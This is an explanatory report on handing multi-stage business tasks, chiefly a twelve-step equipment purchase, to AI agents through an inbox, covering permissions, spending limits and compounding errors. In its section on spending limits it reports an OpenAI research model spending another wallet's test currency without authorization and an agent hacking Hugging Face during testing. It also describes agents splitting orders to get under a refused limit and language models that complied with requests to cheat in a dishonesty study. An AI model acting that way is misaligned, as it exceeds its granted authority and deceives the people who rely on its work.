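# Delegating multi-stage business processes to AI agents through an inbox

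## What an agent inbox is and how a delegated task moves through it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using software tools over many steps. It can query a database, fill in a form, send an email and read the reply, and it uses the results to choose its next action. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI began selling agents that carry out long office tasks, sometimes for days, while the employee who handed over the task does other work. This report calls that employee the delegator and calls one execution of the task, from hand-over to final report, a run.

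Nobody watches the agent during a run, so it needs a way to reach people. The agent inbox is a queue where agents leave questions, approval requests, errors and finished work. The reviewer is the person who reads an item and decides what to do about it. This is often the delegator, though a purchasing department might assign the whole queue to one clerk. An escalation is a step that the agent, or a rule governing it, has stopped and passed to a person for a decision.

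A company might give an agent 200 equipment purchases a month, each worth $8,000. Each purchase takes the agent twelve steps, from reading the request to scheduling the payment. The agent therefore handles $1.6 million of spending and 2,400 steps a month, and the company has to decide how many of those steps a person should review.

### Chat, approval of every step, and delegation

In a chat, a person types a request, waits for the answer and types the next request. Nothing starts until somebody writes a message, and each conversation keeps one person occupied. An employee who handled the company's 200 purchases this way would have to start a conversation for each one and stay with it to the end.

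A more cautious arrangement lets the agent work through the process but requires approval before each action. The company would then have to give 2,400 approvals a month, or about 115 every working day. At one minute each, they would take 40 hours a month, a full working week. Every purchase would also be held up whenever the reviewer was busy, such as during an afternoon of meetings.

Delegation through an inbox reverses the default, so the agent continues unless something stops it. The company's reviewers receive 200 final reports a month, about ten per working day, plus any questions and errors that come up during the runs. If the agent asks a question in one run out of five, that adds 40 items a month. Almost all of the time saved comes from steps that no person looks at, which are also the source of the risk.

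In a position between the last two, the agent doesn't wait for a person, but the person can open a run at any time, look at every step so far and correct one. *UX for Agents, Part 2*, an early post on the subject from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls this being "on the loop", as distinct from "in the loop", where the agent waits for the person's input. Someone who finds a mistake at step 4 of 10 can enter the right action there, tell the agent what it did wrong and have it try again, or change its instructions and rerun everything from that point. Most inbox products offer some version of this, but it helps only if somebody chooses to look, and a delegator with 200 runs a month has little reason to open one that has triggered no alert.

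### From an email assistant to office software

LangChain's first example was an email assistant. It answered simple messages itself and asked its owner on Slack about the ones he wanted to decide personally, such as conference invitations and complicated bug reports. He called this an "Agent Inbox", but observed that it was really an inbox for humans to assist agents, which he found slightly chilling.

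The fuller account came in January 2025. Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, proposed agents that respond to events as well as to messages from a person, and that can work on several events at once. An arriving email can start such an agent, and so can a timer. He did not expect these agents to be fully autonomous, and he sorted their contact with people into three kinds:

- **Notify.** The agent points out something that matters but that it has no power to act on. Chase's example is a document waiting for his signature.
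- **Question.** The agent lacks a piece of information and asks for it instead of guessing. An assistant cannot know whether its owner wants to attend a conference unless somebody has told it.
- **Review.** The agent has prepared an action, such as an email to a client, and a person must approve it, edit it or send it back with comments.

Chase suggested hard-coding the review for actions that are dangerous enough. An approval gate is a step that cannot proceed until a person approves it. For the equipment buyer, the obvious step to gate is the purchase order. An example of a question would be which of two offices should receive the goods.

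People were already in Slack all day, but notifications piled up there and were easy to lose, and replying in a thread was about the only way to respond. Chase therefore built the inbox as a separate screen, modelled on a mix of an email inbox and a customer support ticketing system. It showed every open line of communication between a person and an agent. The ticketing model matters more as the volume grows, because a ticket can have an owner and stays open until somebody settles it, whereas an email counts as dealt with once somebody has read it. The first version sorted items only by time and served a single user, with priorities and assignment to colleagues still to come.

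Chase, who had a product to promote, argued that human contact lowers the stakes of putting an agent to work, resembles the way colleagues talk to each other, and gives the agent answers to learn from. He even promised that no errant email will go out if a reviewer has to approve each one first, but this holds only if the reviewer recognises the error.

On 22 April 2026, Google announced an agent inbox for ordinary office workers. *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force* (Gholami, 2026) describes agents that run for hours to days in Google's cloud, on work such as financial reconciliation, and a screen for managing them called Inbox. It sorts notifications into groups, including "Needs your input", "Errors" and "Completed". Google planned to release the features over the following months. On 24 April, *7 highlights from Google Cloud Next '26* (Talbott, 2026) called the screen "Agent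 Inbox", which was LangChain's term.

Google's groups do not exactly match Chase's three kinds of contact. "Needs your input" seems to cover both questions and reviews, so a request for a missing address can appear alongside a request to approve $8,000. Chase's list has no counterpart to "Errors", but an agent that runs for days will run into failed websites and expired passwords that someone needs to be told about. In October, Google followed with a general workplace agent called Gemini. According to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026), workers give it a task and get back a finished product, and it can create temporary "sub-agents" that work together over several days.

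OpenAI developed a similar approach over several releases. In April 2026 it introduced workspace agents, which a team shares and which keep working in the cloud after the team has gone home. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presented ChatGPT Work, which can work on one project for hours. Dots followed on 29 September. They are always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported that dots message their users with progress, questions and decisions, and that they follow built-in rules on when to ask for approval, which users can add to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester agreed. A dot with no assigned task looks for useful things to do, but according to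 The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, OpenAI restricts it to reading in that mode, so it cannot send messages or change anything in an app.

OpenAI first offered dots on its more expensive plans, then made them available to everyone on the Business Standard plan on 19 November, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). In early December, OpenAI extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The same update made dots less likely to ask again for permission the user had already given.

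A dot has no single inbox. Its questions can arrive in ChatGPT, in Slack or by text message, and OpenAI plans to give each dot an email address. This scatters notifications again, the problem that drove Chase away from Slack. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes OpenAI's activity view, which partly solves this by listing what a dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished. The user can also stop a task there.

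OpenAI also offers companies specialist dots, according to its *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement. Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots* reported that OpenAI was working with Microsoft so that businesses could manage these dots through Agent 365, Microsoft's software for overseeing agents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and the accounting firm PwC were building a procurement agent inside OpenAI's own finance department, alongside agents that monitor payments for exceptions and check invoices against company policy. An earlier internal agent reads contracts overnight and leaves the results for people to review in the morning. OpenAI has since extended that agent's design to procurement, compliance and the month-end close of the accounts.

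Microsoft's Copilot Cowork went on general sale on 16 June. It keeps working when the employee's laptop is off and pauses for approval before important actions, according to @IT's *「Claudeより4割安い」 M365のExcel/メール操作を丸投げする「Copilot Cowork」“従量課金”の落とし穴* (2026). In November Microsoft began previewing agents with their own accounts and mailboxes, at $1 a month before usage charges, according to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026). A mailbox of this kind, which a supplier can write to, is different from an agent inbox, which holds what agents have left for people.

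### How many companies work this way

Most available numbers come from vendors and count things other than runs. Six months after Agent 365 launched in May, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it. A registered agent may work every day or may not have run since its first test. Microsoft also reported more than 30 million paid seats for its Copilot assistant in July, and more than 120,000 customers for Foundry, its platform for building agents, in October. Observer pointed out that the seat counts measure licences sold. They also overstate access to delegation, because Copilot Cowork is off by default and carries a usage charge on top of the licence.

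Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary said in July that 87% of the companies in the Nikkei 225 share index, or about 196, use AI agents, according to クラウド Watch's *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026). The percentage doesn't measure how much each company uses them, since a firm with one agent in one department and a firm with thousands can both count as users. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* gives OpenAI's totals as 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Those totals give some idea of how many people could delegate work to a dot, but very little of how many do.

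Survey evidence is much weaker. Britain's tax authority asked staff in a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot how much time the software saved them, and they estimated an average of about an hour a week. Observer noted that only 45% of the employees randomly assigned a licence answered, and that the answers were their own guesses. The trial also tested an assistant for individual employees, so it has little bearing on what happens when a company hands over a whole process.

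Individual companies have given more concrete accounts, though those reporting the most striking results also sell the software. According to TechTarget's *MIT EmTech* (2026), ServiceNow, which makes workplace automation systems, told a conference in April that it had put agents on its internal service desk. It moved 85% of the desk's employees to higher-level jobs. The rest now manage the agents and resolve the cases the agents cannot, which effectively makes them reviewers. OpenAI says its own tools let a contracts team process five times as many contracts without adding staff.

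By December 2026, tens of millions of office workers probably had access to such an agent or would have had it if an administrator changed a setting. None of these figures measures how many purchases or compliance checks agents now complete from start to finish.

### How a run pauses and resumes

A run begins with a trigger, which can be a person's instruction, an event such as a new request form, or a schedule. After the agent takes its first step, the software around it saves the state of the run, meaning the information gathered so far and the point reached in the process. Chase described this for LangGraph, LangChain's toolkit, which saves the state between actions. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent needs the saved state to resume a half-finished purchase after a long pause.

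If a run needs a person, LangGraph's built-in "interrupt" function can halt it and contact the user. Waiting for the answer is hard because a reviewer may take days, and in that time a server may restart or an engineer may install a new version of the program. *Reliable Human-in-the-Loop*, a guide from DBOS, which makes software for long-running processes, shows one way to handle these interruptions. The program waits for a message until a deadline, which can be hours or days away. It has already saved its progress and the deadline in a database, so after a crash it reads them back and continues waiting.

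Just before it starts to wait, the run changes its published status from "working" to "pending approval". In the DBOS design, the inbox is just a search of the company's unfinished runs for those with that status, so each item is a view of a paused run rather than a separate message.

The reviewer opens the item and clicks a button, and the software uses the run's identification number to send it the answer. The database stores the answer first, so it cannot get lost on the way. If the answer is an approval, the status returns to "working" and the agent continues from where it stopped. In DBOS's sample code, any other outcome, whether a refusal or a missed deadline, ends the run. This is prudent where money is concerned, but it also means that a purchase can be cancelled because the reviewer was on holiday and never saw the request.

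Saved state has two limits that matter for purchasing. First, it can go out of date while the agent is stopped, because a supplier's quote may lapse over a long weekend or another run may spend the same budget. A careful design has the agent check such facts again when it resumes. Second, returning to an earlier saved state resets only the agent and doesn't cancel an order that a supplier has already received.

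### The twelve-step purchase

The table below shows the equipment buyer's process in its simplest form, with no approval gates. For each step, the right-hand column gives an example of something that could put it in the inbox.

| Step | Does the delegator see it happen? | What could bring it to the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | Yes, having written it | The specification is unclear |
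| 2. Check the budget | No | Too little money remains |
| 3. Find suppliers | No | Nobody stocks the item |
| 4. Request quotes | No | No supplier replies |
| 5. Compare the quotes | No | The cheapest has a shorter warranty |
| 6. Screen suppliers against sanctions lists | No | A supplier's name resembles a listed one |
| 7. Check supplier documents | No | An insurance certificate has expired |
| 8. Choose a supplier | No | Two offers are equally good |
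| 9. Issue the order | No | The price has risen since the quote |
| 10. Confirm delivery | No | The goods are late |
| 11. Match the invoice to order and receipt | No | The amounts differ |
| 12. Schedule payment | No | The supplier's bank details have changed |

Several steps depend on the company's systems of record, the databases it treats as authoritative. The agent reads the budget from the accounting system at step 2 and enters the order in the purchasing system at step 9. The sanctions lists in step 6 are government lists of people and firms with whom business is restricted or forbidden. Step 10 depends on a person even when the inbox stays empty, because someone at the loading bay has to record that the goods arrived.

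Suppose a purchase request comes in on a Monday morning. The agent checks the budget, asks three suppliers for quotes, and has all the quotes by Wednesday. At step 7, it finds that the cheapest supplier's insurance certificate has expired. The run stops, and a question appears under "Needs your input". The delegator is travelling and answers on Friday, choosing the second-cheapest supplier. The agent sends the order a few minutes later. The goods arrive the following Wednesday, and on Thursday the agent matches the invoice and schedules the payment.

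The run has taken ten days, mostly spent waiting for people. If every purchase took that long, about 67 would be open at once, far too many for anyone to follow in separate chat windows. The company could add an approval gate at step 9 or a permission rule, which is a standing instruction that allows an action, blocks it or requires approval first. A gate on every order would give reviewers 200 more items a month and show them one more step of each purchase.

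When the run ends, the agent summarizes what it did in a consolidated report, which goes under "Completed". The surrounding software also keeps an audit log, a record of the agent's actions that the agent does not write itself. The delegator could read this log, but few delegators with 200 purchases a month will. In the Monday purchase, the delegator wrote the request and answered one question about a certificate, and knows about the other ten steps only from the agent's report.

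## Handing over the task: instructions, permissions and spending limits

Before an agent can start a task such as the Monday purchase, someone has to give it a goal, constraints, data access and authority. The goal is the result the delegator wants, such as a laser cutter at a good price. Constraints, such as a delivery date or a list of approved suppliers, limit how the agent may reach that goal. Data access determines what the agent can read, and authority determines what it can commit the company to. For the equipment buyer, authority mostly means the power to send a purchase order, which a supplier can hold the company to.

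People tend to state the goal clearly but leave the agent's authority vague. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a user may want an agent to gather information but expect to make the important decisions themselves. A manager's request to "sort out new monitors for the Leeds office" could mean that the agent should get three quotes for the manager to choose from, or that it should buy the monitors.

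A budget has the same ambiguity. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises users to state explicitly that a spending limit is not permission to spend, because someone who sets aside $100 for a coffee maker may not want one delivered the next day. On a company's request form, $8,000 in the budget field could be the limit for an agreed purchase or a rough estimate for one still under discussion.

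### What "the best price by Friday" leaves out

Suppose the delegator asks the agent to get the best price by Friday on an $8,000 laser cutter. A colleague in purchasing would assume that the price includes delivery, that the machine must run on the workshop's power supply, and that a supplier who demands full payment in advance is a risk. The colleague might remember that the company fell out with one dealer two years ago. They would also know, or ask, whether a discount expires on Friday. If nothing happens on Friday, it makes sense to wait until Monday for a quote that is $900 lower.

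Language models are trained on enough text about purchasing to guess some of this. But an agent cannot work out facts that nobody wrote down, which may include the quarrel with the dealer.

An agent can go wrong by reading an instruction too literally or by guessing too freely. OpenAI tries to prevent both errors in its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The new version requires models to understand what people intend and value, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a passage that also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and the model finds a peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation.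 OpenAI wants the model to ask about the allergy before ordering. It considers it a mistake either to ignore the allergy or to add a note to the restaurant without asking. thezvi thought the dish a poor choice, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but agreed with the principle.

An instruction to get the "best price" also doesn't specify what the agent may say to get it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who wants a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, when the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In purchasing, the equivalent would be inventing a rival quote, which might well bring the price down. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the document that sets out these rules,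 so a company that cares how its agent negotiates should explicitly prohibit such lies in the task instructions.

One remedy is to have the agent restate the task before it begins. In another example from Clubic, the model must propose a definite framework before booking a business trip to London, with a $4,000 cap and 24 hours to finish. It may not go outside that framework, even if that would help the user. The equipment buyer could do the same by listing the specification, the maximum price including delivery, the suppliers it will consider and the point at which it will order. The delegator can read this in about a minute and correct any wrong assumption before the agent acts on it.

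Misunderstandings are harder to correct once the agent starts work. In a chat, the user can usually spot one in the next reply. In a multi-stage run, an agent that takes "best price" to mean the lowest sticker price will search, compare and choose on that basis from step 3 to step 8, then send the order at step 9. The delegator finds out from the final report, if it mentions the assumption. When the same instruction governs 200 purchases a month, the agent may repeat the error many times before anyone notices that the new machines have short warranties.

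### Borrowed credentials or an identity of its own

An agent reaches the company's systems through the employee's account or its own. OpenAI's dots started with the employee's account. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, they use the app connections the user has already set up and share those permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If an employee connected the contracts folder in spring to ask ChatGPT one question, a dot can read that folder in autumn. OpenAI announced in December that a dot can also fill in a login from the user's password manager, with the user's approval.

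An agent that borrows an employee's account gets no more access than the employee has. Connecting an app to ChatGPT does not override the app's own permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026), so an agent working through a clerk's account cannot open records that are closed to the clerk. But the account usually gives the agent much more access than the task requires. An agent buying equipment needs the budget, the supplier list and the purchasing system, while the clerk's account may also open the staff directory and years of email. If a director who can sign for $50,000 delegates the task, the agent may also be able to spend that much.

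Borrowing also makes it harder to tell from the records who issued an order. The purchasing system shows the employee's name whether the employee or the agent typed it. An investigator would have to compare the times in the purchasing system with those in the agent's audit log, and even that might not settle the question if the employee was working on orders during the same hour.

When an agent has its own account, the purchasing system records the agent's name, and an administrator can give the account only the access it needs. OpenAI has previewed specialist dots for company work that have their own identity and credentials, and has tested them internally on procurement and invoice processing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. Microsoft also has agents with their own accounts.

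A separate account has two weaknesses. The purchasing system records which agent placed an order but not who asked for it, so each record must also name the person who delegated the task. The account also tends to accumulate permissions. If 20 departments share one purchasing agent, it needs access to all 20 budgets, and an employee in one department could ask it about another department's budget. The software should check that both the agent and the person delegating the task have permission to see the data.

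The difference is greatest when the company wants to stop an agent. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can disable it without interrupting the employee's work. If the agent uses the employee's account, the administrator has to find and remove each of the agent's connections, or suspend the account and interrupt everything else that relies on it. When an employee leaves and the company closes the account, any runs using it stop halfway, perhaps with goods in transit and an invoice due.

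At launch, disconnecting an app from a dot stopped new access but did not delete the information the dot had already saved. Search Engine Journal found that users could not view or edit individual memories, and could clear them only by resetting the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

### Allow, block or ask first

An agent's account determines what it can reach, and permission rules determine what it may do there without a person's agreement. Users of OpenAI's dots can set "Custom Rules" that let the dot act alone, require approval or block the action, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. An automatic review also checks actions that could affect an account or share information against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Some tasks always stay with the user, including changing a password and, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI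 presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones*, moving money between financial accounts.

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the organisation controls permissions for agents shared by a team. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that users choose which tools and data each agent can access, and can require approval before the agent sends an email or creates a calendar entry.

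The company needs purchasing rules with conditions, because a rule about a type of action would treat an $80 order and an $80,000 order the same way. In a Model Spec example similar to step 12 of the equipment purchase, a user has allowed the agent to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The agent should still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. Clubic points out that fraudsters who pose as suppliers often start by requesting this change.

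In OpenAI's example, the model has to recognise that the new bank details matter. A company can avoid depending on that by having ordinary software compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier record and block the payment if they differ, whatever the agent has concluded. This works for any constraint that someone can express as a comparison of numbers or names, but deciding whether a supplier is "reputable" still takes judgment.

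Rules can also depend on how hard an action is to undo. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) rank an agent's actions on five levels. The lowest is working on text that someone supplies, followed by using local tools, reading from outside sources, and making changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records. The highest level covers changes that are hard to reverse, including payments and final submissions. They add that approval does not make an action, such as a payment, any easier to reverse.

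They mainly argue that an agent should have less power to act as people supervise it less, because nobody is there to catch its errors. They class an agent that carries out a whole procurement process, with a person only monitoring, among the hardest to deploy. They rely on reasoning and worked examples, with no measured failure rates, but their argument suggests a practical way to divide the twelve steps. The equipment buyer could read, compare and prepare a pending order alone, while sending the order at step 9 and scheduling the payment at step 12 would need tighter rules.

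People also misjudge how far a permission extends. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes a YouTuber, Matt Robb, who asked Muse, Meta's personal agent, to sell some items online. The agent sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. He complained that it had done so without permission, then realised that he had chosen "allow always" when he meant "allow one time". A delegator who makes the same mistake when approving an order from one supplier could authorise every later order too.

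A safer design ties each approval to the exact details that the reviewer saw. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system that requires new approval if an approved detail changes, such as the delivery address. The system gives each task a permanent number that links the sender's authority, the assigned agent, any approval and the evidence of the result. On customers' computers, agents start with read-only access.

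Hong, who developed this system, tested its components against an application built with LangGraph, in 28 runs with invented data. Both setups withheld the action when the delivery address changed after approval. The tests used mock services for protected actions, and each setup went through each condition once. The results therefore show that developers can build narrow approvals with more than one toolkit, but give little idea of how often such approvals would fail in daily use.

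### Three controls in one agent

Long before AI agents, companies limited authority through segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or system may both initiate and approve the same transaction. In a typical purchasing department, a buyer chooses the supplier, a manager issues the order, and a clerk in accounts matches the invoice to the order and the delivery record. The manager can catch a buyer who accepts an inflated price from a friend's firm, and the clerk, who had no part in the order, can catch a false invoice. Laws on internal control give many companies another reason to keep these jobs separate.

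The equipment-buying agent does all three jobs, at steps 8, 9 and 11. Suppose a supplier's quote includes an optional $1,500 service contract that nobody requested, and the agent mistakes it for part of the machine's price. It chooses the supplier on that basis and includes the contract in the order. Checking the invoice against the order doesn't reveal the mistake, because both include the contract, so the agent schedules the payment. A manager who compared the order with the original request might have asked what the $1,500 was for.

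The only person still outside the agent's control is the worker at the loading bay who records what arrived. That record can reveal a missing machine, but not an inflated price or an unwanted service contract.

A company can restore part of the protection by using separate agents to choose suppliers, issue orders and match invoices, each with its own account. A supplier who tricks the agent that chooses suppliers still cannot make it send a payment, because its account lacks that permission. The company also has to stop agents from using each other's permissions, for example when one that may not issue orders asks another to do it. thezvi notes that under the revised Model Spec, models should not get around a restriction through delegation. In Hong's tests, both systems enforced a similar limit in software and rejected unauthorised handoffs between agents.

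Separate accounts are less effective against honest mistakes. If all three agents run on the same language model, they may misread the same quote in the same way. Suppose each of two checks misses one faulty purchase in ten. Both will miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same ones, in which case the second check adds nothing. In general, if each check misses a share *p* of faulty purchases and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, that is 5.5%.

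If a company makes 20 faulty purchases a month, about 2 a year would get through with independent checks, 13 with a correlation of 0.5, and 24 with identical checks. These rates are illustrative. A company can estimate its own by giving both agents the same set of purchases with known faults and counting how many faults both miss.

Using a model from another developer may reduce the overlap, although models that learned from similar text can share blind spots. The information an agent receives matters as much as its model. An invoice-matching agent that relies on the buying agent's summary will repeat any misunderstanding in it, so it needs the original request, the quote and the delivery record. Ordinary software can do much of the matching without a language model by comparing quantities, unit prices and account numbers. That would let the company's staff concentrate on choosing suppliers,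 which depends less on comparing numbers.

### Spending limits and split orders

A spending limit on individual orders can miss a large purchase that is split into several orders. For example, the company might allow the equipment buyer to issue any order up to $10,000 alone, which leaves some room above the usual $8,000, and require a manager's approval beyond that. If a department then needs three identical workstations at $8,000 each, a single order for $24,000 would go to the manager, but three separate orders would all pass without a person seeing them.

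Several orders can each fall below the spending limit but together exceed it without any intention to evade it. Three employees may have filled in separate forms, or the agent may have split the order because one supplier had only one machine in stock. An agent could also try smaller orders after the system has refused a large one, because they bring it closer to its goal. Employees have long split orders to stay below approval limits, but they had to fill in the extra forms themselves, whereas an agent can place an extra order in seconds.

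A per-purchase limit also doesn't cap total spending. At $10,000 each, 200 orders would come to $2 million, which is $400,000 more than the company expects to spend. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from issuing 400 orders.

A cumulative limit counts earlier orders as well. The agent may place an order alone only if that order, plus everything it has already ordered for the same need in the past 30 days, comes to at most $10,000. It can order the first workstation alone for $8,000. The second would bring the total to $16,000, so that order goes to the inbox. The reviewer should see the first order beside it, because the second looks harmless by itself.

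Defining "the same need" is the difficult part. If the company groups orders by supplier, an agent can buy the three workstations from three suppliers without triggering the limit. A regular supplier with 20 legitimate orders a month, meanwhile, would trigger it on the second order. Grouping by department and type of equipment catches the workstations whichever suppliers they come from, but it also stops a department that needs two unrelated computers in the same month, and it misses an order placed on day 31. The company will have to accept some false alarms. It can also cap the agent's total orders at, say, $1.7 million a month, which leaves room for 12 more purchases than usual and limits the damage if the grouping fails.

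A spending limit has to count orders when the agent issues them, since payment may follow weeks later. With dozens of runs open at once, two might both read that $9,000 remains in a budget and each spend $8,000. To prevent this, the purchasing system should check the limit and reserve the money in a single operation, then release the reservation if someone cancels the order.

A spending limit written into the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows them, which is a reason to put the limit in the purchasing system instead. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model with no funds for a coding task searched 362 addresses, found an account it could open and spent test currency from it. The model had judged this acceptable because the currency had no real-world value. According to CNA,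 OpenAI has also disclosed that, during testing, an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither case provides a failure rate, but both suggest that a limit is weak if it depends on the model's cooperation.

A limit in the purchasing system covers only orders placed through that system. Tom's Guide notes that a dot can make approved purchases with cards already saved on a shop's website, as well as through OpenAI's own payment service. If an employee has saved the company card on a supplier's site, a dot could therefore buy there without going through the purchasing system, so the company should remove the card or set a limit with the bank.

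### Whether people cheat more when they delegate

A delegator may also leave out a constraint on purpose. "Get the price down, I don't need to know how" asks for a result but lets the delegator deny asking for anything improper. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use machines this way.

The researchers used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees ten die rolls on a screen and reports each result, earning the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten reported sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. They varied how people instructed the program. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results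 were almost the same as in the first study.

| How the person took part | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out a lie, as they would by writing "if 2, report 6". The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to explain this way because the rules were completely explicit, and the researchers had not expected it.

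The figure for the dial needs careful reading because only one of the seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The researchers also compared the numbers that people or their programs reported, which doesn't depend on that cut-off, and their main findings held.

Employees instruct real agents in words, and Köbis and colleagues tested this kind of instruction in a third study. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. Outside raters put the share at 40%.

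GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. A fourth study replaced the dice with earned income that participants had to declare, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. In that study, the models complied with about 60% of requests to cheat fully. Across the two tasks, people acting as agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of these requests, even though refusing cost them money.

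The researchers then tried three warnings against dishonesty: a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only version that stopped the three newer models from complying in most cases.

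Companies differ from this experiment in ways that could make cheating more or less likely. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and nobody could lose a job over it. An employee who gets a lower price dishonestly doesn't usually keep the savings, though they may help with a bonus or a target. In the die-roll task, only lying could raise the payoff, whereas an agent told to cut costs can negotiate honestly or find another supplier. An instruction to cut costs is therefore less clearly a request to cheat, and it is harder to tell afterwards whether it was one.

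The 25% for written instructions is a better guide to office delegation than the 85% for the dial. But a manager who tells an agent only to reduce equipment costs by 8% is doing something similar to setting the dial, because the instruction gives the agent a target and leaves the method open.

The compliance rates come from models released in 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for current ones. The finding about human agents is less likely to become outdated. When a manager wants something improper from a purchasing department, a buyer has to carry it out, and the buyer can refuse or ask for the request in writing. Replacing the buyer with an AI agent removes this control, which company procedures may never have mentioned. However, instructions to an AI agent are stored as text, whereas a spoken hint to a buyer leaves no written record. Köbis and colleagues also acknowledge that delegating to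 machines may leave more evidence.

The outright ban worked, but they were not encouraged, because someone has to write a separate ban for every task. That is a serious obstacle for a general assistant, but a company that runs the same twelve steps 200 times a month has to write the ban only once. The purchasing form could end every request with a sentence forbidding the agent to mention a rival quote it has not received.

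## What can go wrong while nobody is watching

Permissions and spending limits cap the damage an agent can do, but an agent that respects every limit can still buy the wrong machine. The agent has twelve chances to make a mistake in each purchase, and the delegator sees almost none of them.

### How errors build up over twelve steps

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of getting all twelve steps right is 0.99 to the power 12, or 0.886. About 23 of the month's 200 purchases would then contain at least one error.

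| Accuracy of each step | Purchases without an error | Purchases with an error, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 2 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 23 |
| 95% | 54.0% | 92 |

These counts include trivial errors, such as a misspelled contact name, so 23 faulty purchases are not 23 losses of $8,000. The table also assumes that errors are independent, but in real runs one error can make another more or less likely.

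Agents correct some of their own mistakes. If the equipment-buying agent enters a supplier number that doesn't exist, the purchasing system rejects it and the agent looks up the right one. If it misreads a price at step 5, it may notice at step 9, when it fills in the order from the original quote. If it corrects half of its errors before they matter, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and faulty purchases fall from 23 to about 12.

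Other errors affect every later step. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders. If it loses its place once, it may apply every later decision to the wrong record, even if it does each calculation correctly. Likewise, an agent that misreads the required voltage at the start of an equipment purchase can compare, order and pay for the wrong machine without making another mistake.

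Because errors cluster this way, the average accuracy of a step doesn't show how many purchases go wrong. At 99% accuracy, the agent gets about 24 of the month's 2,400 steps wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 23 purchases. If they all came from mistakes at step 1 that made the eleven later steps wrong too, they would affect only two.

An error can also repeat across purchases if it comes from something that every run reads. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a $45,000 invoice. The company's procurement department must now review any invoice above $25,000, but the agent's written procedure still has the old limit of $50,000, so the agent skips the review. It then retrieves a supplier record with a flag that requires a review, but ignores the flag because the procedure doesn't mention that field. Finally, it finds that procurement hasn't yet approved the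 order, but still counts the order as a match because the amounts agree. An agent with this procedure would probably skip the review for every invoice between the two limits.

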